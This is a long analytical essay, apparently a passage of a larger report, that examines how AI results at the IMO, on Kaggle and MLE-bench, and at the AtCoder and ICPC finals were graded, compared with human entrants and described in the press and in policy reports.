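IMO marking involves long negotiation. The markers, called coordinators, first solve the problem themselves and then write a marking scheme before seeing any student's work. Evan Chen, a coordinator who blogs as vEnhance, recalls that a first draft of the scheme took almost a whole day. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that coordinators settle marks using a confidential scheme, arguments from team leaders and discussion among themselves to keep the scores consistent.

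DeepMind sent its proofs to IMO coordinators for marking, while OpenAI had former IMO contestants mark its proofs. In *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*, DeepMind's Thang Luong says that anyone who skipped official marking "might have lost one point and gotten silver". This was a reasonable worry because OpenAI's score was exactly on the gold cutoff. If official markers had an independent 5% chance of deducting something from each of its five proofs, OpenAI would have had a 23% chance of getting silver.

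Official marking was less formal than the term suggests. The coordinator's account describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to judge proofs on the spot. No formal agreement governed how AI companies took part. Another account by a marker, *IMO 2025* (2025), says that claims that AI solutions were "officially graded" are misrepresentations "at best", because consulting a few coordinators is different from using channels that IMO officials have endorsed. Its author wanted an arbiter outside the companies to set and publish the conditions.

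The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed DeepMind's 35 points and said graders had found the proofs clear and precise. But he said the IMO "cannot validate the methods", which covered how much computing power was used, whether any person had helped, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. Luong and Lockhart's announcement ends with a similar caution.

OpenAI also faced a complaint about timing. The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter, reported a dispute over whether the company had ignored the organisers' request to delay announcing AI results so that they would not overshadow the students. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in a reply quoted by Willison that his company had held back its own result for this reason. OpenAI's Noam Brown answered that an IMO board member had asked OpenAI to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that it had done so.

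OpenAI's best answer to the complaint about self-marking was to put its proofs on GitHub, where any mathematician could check them. Self-marking is a smaller problem for proofs than it would be for essays, because readers can find gaps in an argument themselves. They still can't tell from the text how many other attempts the company discarded or whether someone guided the system toward the solution.

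### 2026: full marks

The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai, and seven of the 666 students scored 42. Within days, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (which runs the social media app known in English as RedNote), each reported the same score for an AI system. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* gives Xiaohongshu's account of the test, in which companies received the problems after the students had finished, had to submit within a set time and could not intervene, and the IMO's organisers then marked the proofs. These rules would address several of the 2025 complaints, but the description comes from the company that benefits from them. According to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, Xiaohongshu's model was still in beta and was the lightest of a family of three.

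Anthropic published a more detailed test of its Claude Opus 5 model, run outside the contest. It asked the model for a rigorous proof of each problem, gave it no tools, and let it write at most 256,000 tokens per attempt. The model produced four proofs of each problem, and three AI models, two of them Anthropic's own, accepted all 24. Human experts then marked one proof per problem, chosen in advance by its position in the packet, and gave each 7 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions one departure from this procedure. When an attempt ran out of tokens, Anthropic tried again with a lower reasoning setting, and one of the 24 proofs came from such a retry.

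| | DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | DeepMind, 2025 | Xiaohongshu, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 | 35 | 35 | 42 | 42 |
| Gold cutoff | 29 | 35 | 35 | 29 | 29 |
| Time | Two to three days | 4.5-hour sessions | 4.5-hour sessions | A limit of unstated length | Token limit, no stated time |
| Markers | Two mathematicians | Former contestants | IMO coordinators | IMO organisers, by the company's account | AI models, then human experts |

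Outsiders could now run such tests themselves. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four leading models and reported 42 points for each, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cline, which makes a coding tool, tested eight models and got 35 for Kimi K3. The 7-point difference for one model on the same six problems fits Tao's warning.

Cline's result for a cheap model also needs some care to interpret. The table splits each score into points from complete and incomplete proofs.

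| Model | Score | Complete proofs | Points from incomplete proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 5 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 3 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 3 | 9 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | 3 | 9 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 16 | 1 | 9 |

Cline claimed in a headline that DeepSeek V4 Flash "wins IMO Gold on 12 cents", but "gold" is a generous description of the result. The model completed the same three proofs as GLM 5.2, and its other nine points were partial credit from AI graders. With two points fewer, it would have earned silver. Cline also ran every model several times and kept the best score on each problem, which especially helps a model with incomplete proofs. If each attempt at three unsolved problems were equally likely to earn 1 point or 4, a single attempt at each would earn 7.5 points in total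 on average, while the best of three attempts at each would earn 10.9. The 12 cents cover only the best run. Cline is open about all of this and published the proofs, and 30 points is still far above the students' median of 16.

### Which objections still hold

Most of the earlier objections no longer applied to the best models in the 2026 tests. Claude Opus 5's perfect score was 13 points above the gold cutoff, so it would still have been well above the cutoff if a strict marker had taken a point off every proof. Nobody translated the problems into a formal language for it. Its training data ended in May, two months before the exam.

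Choosing the best of many attempts can't explain the result either, because all 24 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, and that chance were below about 88%, the probability of 24 successes would be less than 5%. Even a model with an 88% chance on each problem, given one attempt at each, would complete at least five of the six proofs roughly 85% of the time, and so score at least 35 points.

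Anthropic doesn't state how long the model took, but the token limit allows a rough estimate. Three proofs of the maximum length come to 768,000 tokens. To write them one after another in a 4.5-hour session, a model would need to write about 47 tokens per second, or about 16 per second on each proof if it worked on all three at once. Large commercial models typically write dozens of tokens per second, so the model probably didn't need much more time than contestants get, though the retry would have added some.

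The objection that olympiad problems have little to do with research is also much weaker now. Riehl quoted Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and been "in no position to help" its research mathematicians. That is surely typical of an 18-year-old. But Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians who started trying the models after the 2025 golds and were soon using them to prove new results, sometimes doing in a day what would once have taken weeks. The new theorems are much better evidence of research ability than any medal, but the olympiad results turned out to be a useful early sign.

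Dolinar's point about validation has been only partly answered. Anyone can now repeat a test on a released model, but for an unreleased system, readers must still trust the company's account of human help and computing power. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a separate student contest, wrote rules for AI entrants before its August 2026 event. The organizers release the tasks to companies when the students start, give them six hours for three problems, allow 50 submissions per problem, and score every entry in the same environment on Kaggle, a data-science website (IOAI, 2026). Each company still runs its own model, so the rules set the time limit and scoring but don't limit how much computing power an entrant uses.

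## Kaggle medals and the Grandmaster claim

Kaggle's highest title usually takes years to earn, while a student can win an olympiad medal in two days. Kaggle hosts data-science contests that last weeks or months. Entrants receive data with known answers, such as photographs of leaves labelled by species, and train a program to predict the hidden answers for a second set. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows each team's score on part of the hidden answers. The final ranking comes from a private leaderboard based on the rest, so a team that tuned its program to the public scores can fall at the end.

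In November 2024, a team from Huawei and University College London announced that its system, Agent K, had reached "Kaggle Grandmaster level". Agent K had not earned the title, and none of its six "gold medals" came from the kind of contest that awards them.

### Medals and titles

Medals depend on a team's final place and the number of teams.

| Medal | Under 100 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 or more teams |
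|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Top 10% | Top 10 | Top 10, plus one per 500 teams | Top 10, plus one per 500 teams |
| Silver | Top 20% | Top 20% | Top 50 | Top 5% |
| Bronze | Top 40% | Top 40% | Top 100 | Top 10% |

Kaggle normally awards medals only in "featured" contests, which often have prize money, and in "research" contests. "Playground" contests are for practice, and any user can set up a "community" contest, for example for a class.

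A competitor needs five gold medals to become a Grandmaster. NVIDIA's profile of one of its engineers, Kazuki Onodera, says that this took him four years and that only about 300 of Kaggle's 19 million users hold the title.

### Agent K's six golds

Agent K uses Qwen2.5-72B, an open language model, to write code that prepares a contest's data, trains prediction models and submits the results. Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level*, selected 79 contests, nearly all of which had already ended. They list every contest, but the only selection criteria they give are varied data and a high average number of entrants. One beginners' exercise with 106,930 teams accounts for more than half of all the teams in the contests that use tables of data.

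The reported results cover only 65 of the 79 contests, because Agent K failed to produce an entry in the other 14. It beat at least half the field in 40 contests, which is 62% of the 65 but 51% of all 79.

Kaggle accepts late submissions to many finished contests and scores them on both the public and private leaderboards. The team chose Agent K's final submissions by public score alone, as a live entrant would have to, and looked up where the best of them would have placed on the private leaderboard. This is fair, but the team then applied the medal thresholds to every contest, whether or not it had awarded medals.

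| Contest | Type | Teams | Places that count as gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| sbu-ai-finalproject | Community | 37 | About 4 |
| sign-language-image-classification | Community | 41 | About 4 |
| world-championship-2023-embryo-classification | Community | 111 | 10 |
| playground-series-s3e15 | Playground | 693 | 11 |
| playground-series-s3e9 | Playground | 765 | 11 |
| sentiment-analysis-on-movie-reviews | Playground | 860 | 11 |

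The first contest's name suggests a university class project. Only 11 of the 65 contests were featured or research contests, and Agent K won no gold or silver medals in them. One of its three silvers came from the beginners' exercise, where any place in the top 5,346 would have been enough for a silver.

Entering so many contests also helped. Six golds in 65 contests is a rate of about 9%, and a person with that rate would need about 54 contests to win five golds. The Grandmaster title depends on the number of golds, not the rate, so a system that can enter dozens of old contests in parallel has a large advantage over someone who spends weeks on each.

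### The rating against 5,856 people

Grosnit and colleagues also rated Agent K with Elo-MMR, a system that Ebtekar and Liu designed for contests with many entrants. They compared Agent K with the 5,856 people who had entered at least three of the same contests. Its rating of 1542 was higher than about 63% of theirs. The paper describes this result as comparable to Expert, two levels below Grandmaster.

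The paper also supports its claim by noting that the same rating fell within the middle half of the Grandmasters' ratings. This means that at least a quarter of the Grandmasters in the group had ratings that 37% of the group exceeded, probably because the ratings cover only the shared contests, most of which were for practice. A Grandmaster has little to gain in a practice contest and may submit one quick attempt, which is much easier to match than the work that earned the title.

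The paper concedes most of this near the end. It says that "Grandmaster-level" does not mean a formal title, that some of the contests were easier than others, and that some did not award medals. It also mentions plans to enter live contests. The paper's title makes the claim without these serious qualifications.

### The revised claim

The team later revised the paper and dropped "Grandmaster" from its title, which became *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance*. The new test covers 81 contests, some from as late as 2025. In the contests that awarded medals, Agent K would have won four golds and four silvers. In the others, its results were equivalent to five golds, four silvers and twelve bronzes.

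This result is much stronger than the first because it includes golds in featured contests. Even if late entries counted, it would still be one gold short of the five required for the Grandmaster title.

Agent K's revised rating is 1694, in the top 18% of 7,311 people and slightly above the median of the Masters among them. Master is the level just below Grandmaster, and the paper describes Masters as the top 2% of more than 200,000 users. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) repeats the comparison with Masters but omits the top 18% figure. A reader could easily conclude that Agent K is among the best 1% of data scientists on Kaggle, even though about 1,300 of the 7,311 people in the comparison group had higher ratings.

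### MLE-bench: 75 old contests with new tests

OpenAI had published a more cautious test, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a month before the Agent K paper. The researchers started with 5,673 finished Kaggle contests. They excluded all community contests, the source of half of Agent K's original golds, because Kaggle vets them less rigorously. They screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75.

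Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a contest ends. In those cases, the team usually set aside 10% of the original training data as a new test, gave the AI system the rest, and compared the system's score on this test with the old private leaderboard.

The best system combined OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, a program that repeatedly prompts a model to improve its code. It won a medal in 16.9% of contests and averaged seven golds, one more than Agent K's original total. Chan and colleagues noted that five golds are enough for a human to become a Grandmaster. But they listed three problems with the comparison: not all the contests awarded medals, the data and grading had changed, and the system could use newer technology than many of the original entrants had.

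Grosnit and colleagues objected that a high rank on a new test might not correspond to a high rank on the original leaderboard. This is a reasonable concern. If a program predicts 90% of answers correctly, its measured accuracy on a 10,000-item test has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, which can span many places near the top of a large leaderboard. Some of this luck cancels out among the original contestants, who all faced the same items, but not between them and a system tested on different items. Averaging over 75 contests reduces the error.

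Other conditions probably lowered the result. The system had 24 hours per contest instead of weeks or months. Kaggle entrants can often submit up to five times a day and see their public scores, but on MLE-bench the system could check only whether its file was valid.

### Eight attempts and one choice

o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% with one attempt at each contest to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o, a weaker model, needed six attempts to reach 17.0%, about what o1-preview achieved with one. Giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 raised its rate from 8.7% to 11.8%.

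The 34.1% is a pass@k figure, so one medal-winning attempt out of eight counts as a success. A live entrant may produce many solutions but must choose the final submissions before seeing the private leaderboard. The medal rate a system could achieve live therefore depends on how well it can recognise its best attempt. GPT-4o's medal count sometimes fell as it worked longer because AIDE had switched to a worse solution.

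### What changes after a contest ends

**Solutions become public.** Winners often explain their methods on Kaggle's forums, and entrants publish their code in "notebooks". For *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), researchers selected ten MLE-bench contests and aimed for about 1,000 or more scored public notebooks for each. Some developers give their systems such material directly. According to *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*, the agent AutoMind can consult 3,237 forum posts from 455 Kaggle contests.

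Chan and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-4o was relying on remembered solutions. When they rewrote the contest descriptions to make them hard to recognise, GPT-4o's medal rate only fell from 8.5% to 8.4%. It also did no better on contests whose web pages and discussions it seemed to know well. These are good tests, but they cover one model from 2024, and the researchers don't claim that the results apply to later models.

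The revised Agent K paper includes results from contests that ended after the model's training cutoff. In two of them, in May 2024 and June 2025, Agent K beat more than 88% of entrants. Memorised solutions can't explain those results, though a bronze medal in a large contest requires beating 90% of entrants.

**Tools improve.** One of Agent K's later golds was in Give Me Some Credit, a contest from 2011. Agent K's tool for tabular data combines three programming libraries that didn't exist then. When the team excluded submissions that used models released after each contest, Agent K kept 19 of its 29 medals. That check removes newer software but not the language model's knowledge of techniques discovered later, so the true effect of later advances could be larger.

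The medals in MLE-bench also suggest that some old contests have become easy. In a contest with 1,000 teams, the top 12 earn gold, the next 38 silver and the next 50 bronze, so an entrant who usually finishes near the medal line should win more bronzes than golds. Yet o1-preview won gold in 9.4% of contests, silver in 4.1% and bronze in 3.4%. More than half of its medals were gold, as one would expect if modern methods had made some of these problems much easier.

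**Abandoned entries remain.** A Kaggle leaderboard includes teams that submitted one rough attempt and left. Suppose a share *a* of the teams did this and all of them rank below the system. If the system is ahead of a share *p* of the whole leaderboard, its share among the teams that kept working is

$$\frac{p-a}{1-a}$$

If 40% of the entries on a leaderboard are abandoned, a system that beats 80% of all entries beats only 67% of the serious ones. Bronze also becomes easier to win, because the top 10% of all teams would be about the top 17% of serious teams. Gold hardly changes in large contests, since it depends mostly on a fixed number of places.

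Newer tools and weak entries may together explain much of an AI agent's high ranking in an old contest. *AgentGA* (2026) reports results on 16 finished contests for its own AI agent and for AutoGluon, a library that automatically trains and combines standard prediction models. AutoGluon finished ahead of 57.89% of human entrants on average, compared with 71.13% for the agent, so beating the typical entrant in an old contest does not require a language model.

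The result also depends heavily on which contests are used. Weco AI had claimed that AIDE, which it developed, beat more than half of human competitors. Chan and colleagues found that the models available at the time would have beaten the median in only about 10% of MLE-bench contests.

### Medal rates in 2026

Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, a website that tracks such results, listed Disarray as the best MLE-bench entry in March 2026. Disarray combines several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it earned medals in 77.78% of the 75 contests. Developers have released stronger models since.

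This is much higher than 16.9%, and old leaderboards can't explain the difference because both systems faced the same ones. Leaked solutions may have helped the newer models more. If a ban on later technology took away the same share of Disarray's medals as of Agent K's, Disarray would still win medals in about half the contests. By October 2024, only nine people had each won medals in 75 Kaggle contests.

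Many developers test only on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easiest contests. Orze (2026), an open-source agent, won medals in 20 of them, or 90.91%, the same share as Disarray. Orze's developers used an H100 processor, which is much faster than the recommended A10. They reported a standard error of zero from a single run, which can't show how much the results vary. The guidelines in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository recommend at least three runs.

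*EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.71%, or six medals in seven contests, with one run each. Its developers sampled the seven contests from the Lite set according to how often earlier agents had won medals in them. They deliberately included three hard ones, so the selection does not seem to favour the agent. But with so few contests, one more failure would have lowered the rate to 71%.

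Some conclusions go beyond what any medal rate can support. *The FM Agent (2025)* suggests that its agent can outperform "the majority of human machine learning researchers" on certain complex tasks. Kaggle entrants include students and hobbyists, and few entrants are researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that Kaggle supplies a clear problem, clean data and a measure of success, while real research often starts without them.

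### First place in a live contest

Live contests avoid most of these problems because nobody has published the winning solution and everyone can use current tools. In March 2026, an NVIDIA data scientist won a live Playground contest on predicting which telephone customers would cancel their contracts. Three AI agents wrote more than 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments, and the winning entry combined 150 of the resulting models.

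The win shows that AI agents can help win first place against current competitors. It does not give the agents a rank of their own, because a person guided them through a method developed by human Grandmasters. It also would not count toward the Grandmaster title, because it came in a Playground contest.

*AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day contest in October 2025 in which 29 teams competed with any AI tools they liked. The organisers also ran AI systems without human help on the same tasks and calculated where they would have ranked. These systems were therefore compared with people working with AI, who are harder to beat than the entrants on a leaderboard from 2011.

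## AI entries in the AtCoder and ICPC finals, 2025 and 2026

Most of the Codeforces and Kaggle figures come from contests that had already ended. AI systems have also worked on new problems at the same time as human finalists, at the AtCoder finals in 2025 and 2026 and at the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). As with Nvidia's run at the 2026 informatics olympiad, this rules out leaked solutions and contests picked for their results. The remaining doubts are mostly about resources, because the AI systems and the finalists had the same problems and time limit but used different computers.

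### Ten hours on one problem

AtCoder's World Tour Finals in Tokyo have two divisions, heuristic and algorithm, with 12 finalists each. AtCoder picks the finalists by their results over a year of contests.

In the heuristic division, all contestants work on the same optimisation problem, such as planning delivery routes, whose best possible answer nobody can compute in a reasonable time. Programs are scored on the quality of their answers, so contestants can keep improving them throughout the contest. The 2025 final lasted ten hours. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) required contestants to wait five minutes between submissions, which allowed about 120 in total. The ranking during the contest was provisional. Afterwards, AtCoder ran each contestant's last program on new inputs, so tuning a program to the scores shown during the contest could hurt its final ranking.

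OpenAI entered a model in an exhibition match that *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2025) had publicized beforehand, so a poor result would have been public, unlike one at the 2025 mathematical olympiad. The model led for most of the contest but finished second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports scores of about 1.81 trillion points for Dębiak and 1.65 trillion for the model, a margin of 9.5%.

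That margin is hard to interpret because the scoring scale is specific to this problem. The same difference in skill could produce a gap of 1% or 50% on another problem.

According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, the model ran without human help and under the same rules as the finalists, but OpenAI did not reveal which model it was. *AI loses in coding duel* (heise online, 2025) describes the model as specially adapted and notes that Dębiak used to work at OpenAI. Dębiak said he was "barely alive" by the end, whereas a program doesn't get tired.

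### OpenAI wins both divisions

The 2026 heuristic final took two days. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) bars submissions between 22:00 and 08:00 but doesn't mention work during those hours. A system could therefore have spent those ten hours improving its program while the human finalists slept. It is unclear whether OpenAI's system did so.

According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organisers chose a problem meant to suit people, but OpenAI still won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. Although it is one expert's guess, his estimate is more useful than a margin in points because days of work mean the same thing on any problem.

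The next day's algorithm final was more like a Codeforces round, with problems that a program either solves or doesn't. OpenAI's models had not been good enough to take part in this division in 2025. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems: A and B worth 900 points each, C worth 1,500, and D and E worth 2,500 each. The contest lasted seven hours, but time only breaks ties, and each failed submission adds five minutes to a contestant's time.

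The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems for 8,300 points, while the runner-up scored 4,300. No human finalist solved C or E, so the runner-up must have solved A, B and D. OpenAI therefore won by five problems to three, and the gap in points looks larger because E was worth so many.

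Fast solutions to easy problems had raised AlphaCode 2's rating, but they can't explain this win. The winning system solved A, B and C quickly, but those were worth only 3,300 points, 1,000 fewer than the runner-up's total. It then got stuck and needed about three hours to solve D, which brought its score to 5,800, enough to win. E only widened the lead. Its several failed attempts at D and E didn't affect its place because nobody tied with it.

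The statement "No human solved C or E" refers to the 12 finalists. AtCoder also set the same problems in its *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026), so other people could try them.

### Twelve problems in Baku

The ICPC is a contest for university teams. At the world finals in Baku on 4 September 2025, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. Each team has three people who share one computer (University of Maryland, *UMD Computer Science Team Achieves Best-Ever Finish at Programming Contest World Finals*, 2025). Teams rank by the number of problems solved, then by total time. For each solved problem, the total includes the minutes from the start of the contest to the correct submission, plus 20 minutes for each earlier failed submission.

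OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems. In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI said that its first submission was correct on 11 problems and that the hardest took nine submissions, for a total of 20. GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The models could run their programs but had no internet access.

The best human team, from St. Petersburg, solved 11 problems with 21 submissions, according to a copy of the official scoreboard kept by UT Austin (2025). It solved the last of these, problem G, in minute 298 of 300. The team may have lacked the time rather than the ability to solve the remaining problem, so OpenAI's lead of one problem was narrower than a perfect score suggests.

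Google's entry, a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved ten problems. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, give its total time as 677 minutes and say this would have placed it second among the university teams. Tokyo also solved ten but needed 1,116 minutes.

Gemini's second place survives a stricter count. It used 17 submissions, according to a commenter on a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings, and it started ten minutes after the teams. If the 677 minutes left out both the penalty for seven failures and the late start on each of ten problems, the full total would be

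$$677 + 7 \times 20 + 10 \times 10 = 917$$

minutes, which is still well below Tokyo's.

Gemini also solved problem C within half an hour, while none of the 139 teams solved it. This is stronger evidence of ability than the total time, though some teams may have avoided C because they saw nobody else solving it. The Decoder suggests that no team solved OpenAI's hardest problem either, but this is probably a mistake. St. Petersburg solved everything except C, and another commenter on the Codeforces post understood OpenAI to be claiming that GPT-5 had solved C, which would make the hardest problem a different one that St. Petersburg did solve.

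VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI* (2025) notes that the organisers supervised the AI systems, which technically didn't compete alongside the human teams. Gemini took part remotely. OpenAI used a special test environment attached to the judging system. A commenter quoted an ICPC statement that OpenAI was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment", but the quotation doesn't specify which restrictions OpenAI avoided.

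The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and accepted, but not how Google had produced them. Google and OpenAI both announced their ICPC results on 17 September, 13 days after the contest, so either could have withheld a bad result more easily than OpenAI could have at AtCoder.

### Equal rules, unequal resources

The table lists the main conditions of each match. Neither company disclosed the computing cost of any of these entries.

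| Entry | Same as for the finalists | Different |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AtCoder heuristic 2025 | Problem, ten hours, submission rules | Hardware, no fatigue |
| OpenAI, AtCoder heuristic 2026 | Problem, two days, overnight ban on submissions | Hardware, no need to sleep |
| OpenAI, AtCoder algorithm 2026 | Five problems, seven hours, scoring | Software that scaled up the computing, no typing |
| OpenAI, ICPC 2025 | Twelve problems, time limit | Special test environment, at least two models, no shared keyboard |
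| Google, ICPC 2025 | Twelve problems, five hours | Remote entry, late start, several agents per problem |

Parallel work has an especially large effect on the ICPC's total time. Suppose ten problems take 30 minutes each. A team that solves them one after another finishes at minutes 30, 60, ..., 300, which add up to 1,650. A system that also needs 30 minutes per problem but works on all ten at once has a total of 300. In general, working in parallel on *n* equally long problems divides the total by $(n+1)/2$.

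Real teams work partly in parallel, since three people can think about three problems while only one types. Tokyo's total was about 1.6 times Gemini's, which parallel work alone could explain. Lin and Cheng write that several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, ran tests and improved their programs using all the agents' attempts. A team of three can do this for one problem, but not for 12 at once on a single computer.

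*OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* (Ticong, 2025) includes hardware among the conditions that AI systems and students shared. The finished programs may well have been judged on the same hardware, but they can't have been written on the same hardware, because each student team used one ordinary computer.

AtCoder restricts this kind of advantage when people use AI. In its long heuristic contests, contestants may not have an AI system automatically generate many outputs and select among them by score, according to AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026). Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the 2026 algorithm entry as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a little added software to scale up computing during the contest. He didn't say whether that software generated and selected candidates. If the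 heuristic entry selected among candidates in this way, it used a method that AtCoder forbids to ordinary contestants.

"The same conditions" therefore means the same rules, not the same effort. That doesn't make the exhibition matches unfair, because everyone knew that one entrant was a machine. How much the result depended on computing power is unknown. In later tests by Vals AI, two newer models got full marks on olympiad problems for a few dollars per test. This suggests that very large budgets are becoming less important, though the AtCoder finals are harder than the olympiad.

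OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder finals in both years. It was also a main sponsor of the 2025 ICPC finals, as a reader noted in a comment on pykello's *ICPC 2025 World Finals Results* (2025). Automatic judging protects the scores, as it does at the informatics olympiad, but a sponsor could still influence the conditions of entry, such as the test environment. Organisers therefore have good reason to publish those conditions in full.

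Comparing times can mislead even for a single problem. The headline of NetEase's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) contrasts a champion's 109 minutes with 12 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The problem came from a Codeforces Div. 1 round on 21 November 2026, in which only the winner, Kevin114514, solved it. But he had seven problems to solve in two hours, and he started this one 39 minutes before his correct submission. The model was given only this problem, five days later, and the testers checked its program on their own computer instead of the Codeforces judge. Comparing 39 minutes with 12 gives a ratio of about three to one, which is fairer than nine to one but still ignores the winner's fatigue and any thought he had given the problem earlier.

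### What a win over twelve finalists is worth

A contest with 12 opponents can't produce a precise rating. If all 12 have the same rating *R*, the expected-rank equation for first place is

$$1 = \frac{12}{1 + 10^{(r-R)/400}}$$

so *r* is about 417 points above *R*, compared with about 1,200 in a field of 1,000, and a wide margin doesn't raise it.

Two wins also leave a lot of uncertainty about how often the system would win. A system with a 22% chance of winning each final would win both about 5% of the time, if the results were independent. Second place in 2025 doesn't by itself show that OpenAI's model was better than a typical finalist, because an entrant exactly as strong as the 12 finalists would finish first or second in about 15% of such contests.

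The details of the 2026 algorithm final are much more informative than the rank. The 12 finalists, among the best in the world, spent a combined total of up to 84 hours on the problems, and none solved C or E. The AI system solved both, which is unlikely to be luck. Minaiev said that in tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved every problem in under an hour. Those tests were retrospective and OpenAI ran them itself, but they suggest that the result in the final was not a one-off. A month after the final, the Nvidia system that Ficek and colleagues built also outscored every contestant at the informatics olympiad.

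The evidence therefore supports the claim that by mid-2026, the best AI systems could beat the best human programmers at new contest problems, given an unknown amount of computing power. It isn't enough to assign them a particular rating or to tell how well they would do with an ordinary amount of computing power.

A longer contest record would cover more types of problem and show how much an AI system's results vary. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, has entered its ALE-Agent in AtCoder's regular heuristic contests. *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent came 21st among about 1,000 people in May 2025. It later beat all 804 human entrants in a four-hour contest, a win Sakana AI attributes to extra computing and the use of several leading models. Each result alone would give a very different impression of the agent, though it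 may also have improved between the two contests.

Such a record is now difficult to build. AtCoder's ban on generative AI, extended in 2025, covers the series that decides who reaches the algorithm final. For long heuristic contests, AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) announces plans for two divisions, one for people alone and one that allows AI. The AI division could provide results over many contests, but mostly for people working with AI rather than AI systems on their own.

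## How the figures reached the press and policy

Most people learn about contest results from news articles, company posts and summaries for policymakers. These are much shorter than the technical papers, and their writers often leave out the comparison group or the test conditions.

### From entrants to programmers

When Google DeepMind announced AlphaCode 2 in December 2023, TechCrunch reported that the system had done better than "an estimated 85% of competitors". It attributed the estimate to Google and gave the number of contests, their divisions and the limit of ten attempts. On 11 December, the headline of *AlphaCode 2* (Kukołowicz, 2023) gave the figure as "better than 85% of programmers". The article's text limits the claim to programmers who took part in similar challenges, but still concludes that the system is better at coding than Kukołowicz, the co-founder of a job website,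 "and possibly you too".

Nobody had measured whether the system outperformed "85% of programmers". The comparison left out most of the best Codeforces users, but it also left out most professional programmers, who might do badly in a contest. The figure could therefore be too low for contest problems, and it has no basis as a claim about programming in general.

The headline of Griffin (2025), *OpenAI o3 claims top 200 global programming ranking at Informatics Olympiad*, merged two separate results. o3's rating would have put it among the top 200 active users of Codeforces, while its score on the olympiad problems was above the gold medal cutoff. Read literally, the headline describes a poor result, because the olympiad has fewer than 400 contestants and 200th place would normally earn no medal.

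The article distinguishes the two results but also states that o3 "competed under standard conditions" at the 2024 olympiad. OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the live contest and tested o3 only afterwards.

### One gold medal, several wordings

Descriptions of AI results at the 2025 mathematical olympiad differ, sometimes even within one document. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI progress, has one of the fullest short descriptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote to inform policymakers, describes the test conditions in some passages and omits them in others. The press release that AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) also omits them. The table adds two news items: The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025),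 which is based on a Reuters report, and ScienceBlog's *2026 Report* (2026).

| Source | Wording | Conditions given with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | "35 points (gold)", up from a silver in 2024 | Time limit, and that the system worked in ordinary language |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, discussion of capabilities | "gold medal-level scores" on five of six problems | "competition-like conditions" |
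| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, start of the same chapter | "Leading systems now perform at gold-medal level" | None |
| AAP | "achieved gold-medal performance" on olympiad questions | None |
| The Express Tribune | Models "won gold medals" | None |
| ScienceBlog | A system "sat" the olympiad "this year and earned a gold medal" | None |

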